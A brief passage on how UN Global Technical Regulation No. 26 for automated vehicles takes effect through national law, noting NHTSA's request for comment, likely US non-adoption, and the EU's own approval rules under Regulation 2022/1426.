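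The other set, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, takes effect only through national law. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, says in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of such a text. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the regulation into federal rules, though it could still influence American regulators. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). GlobalAutoRegs lists at least two further rounds of amendments to the UN texts.
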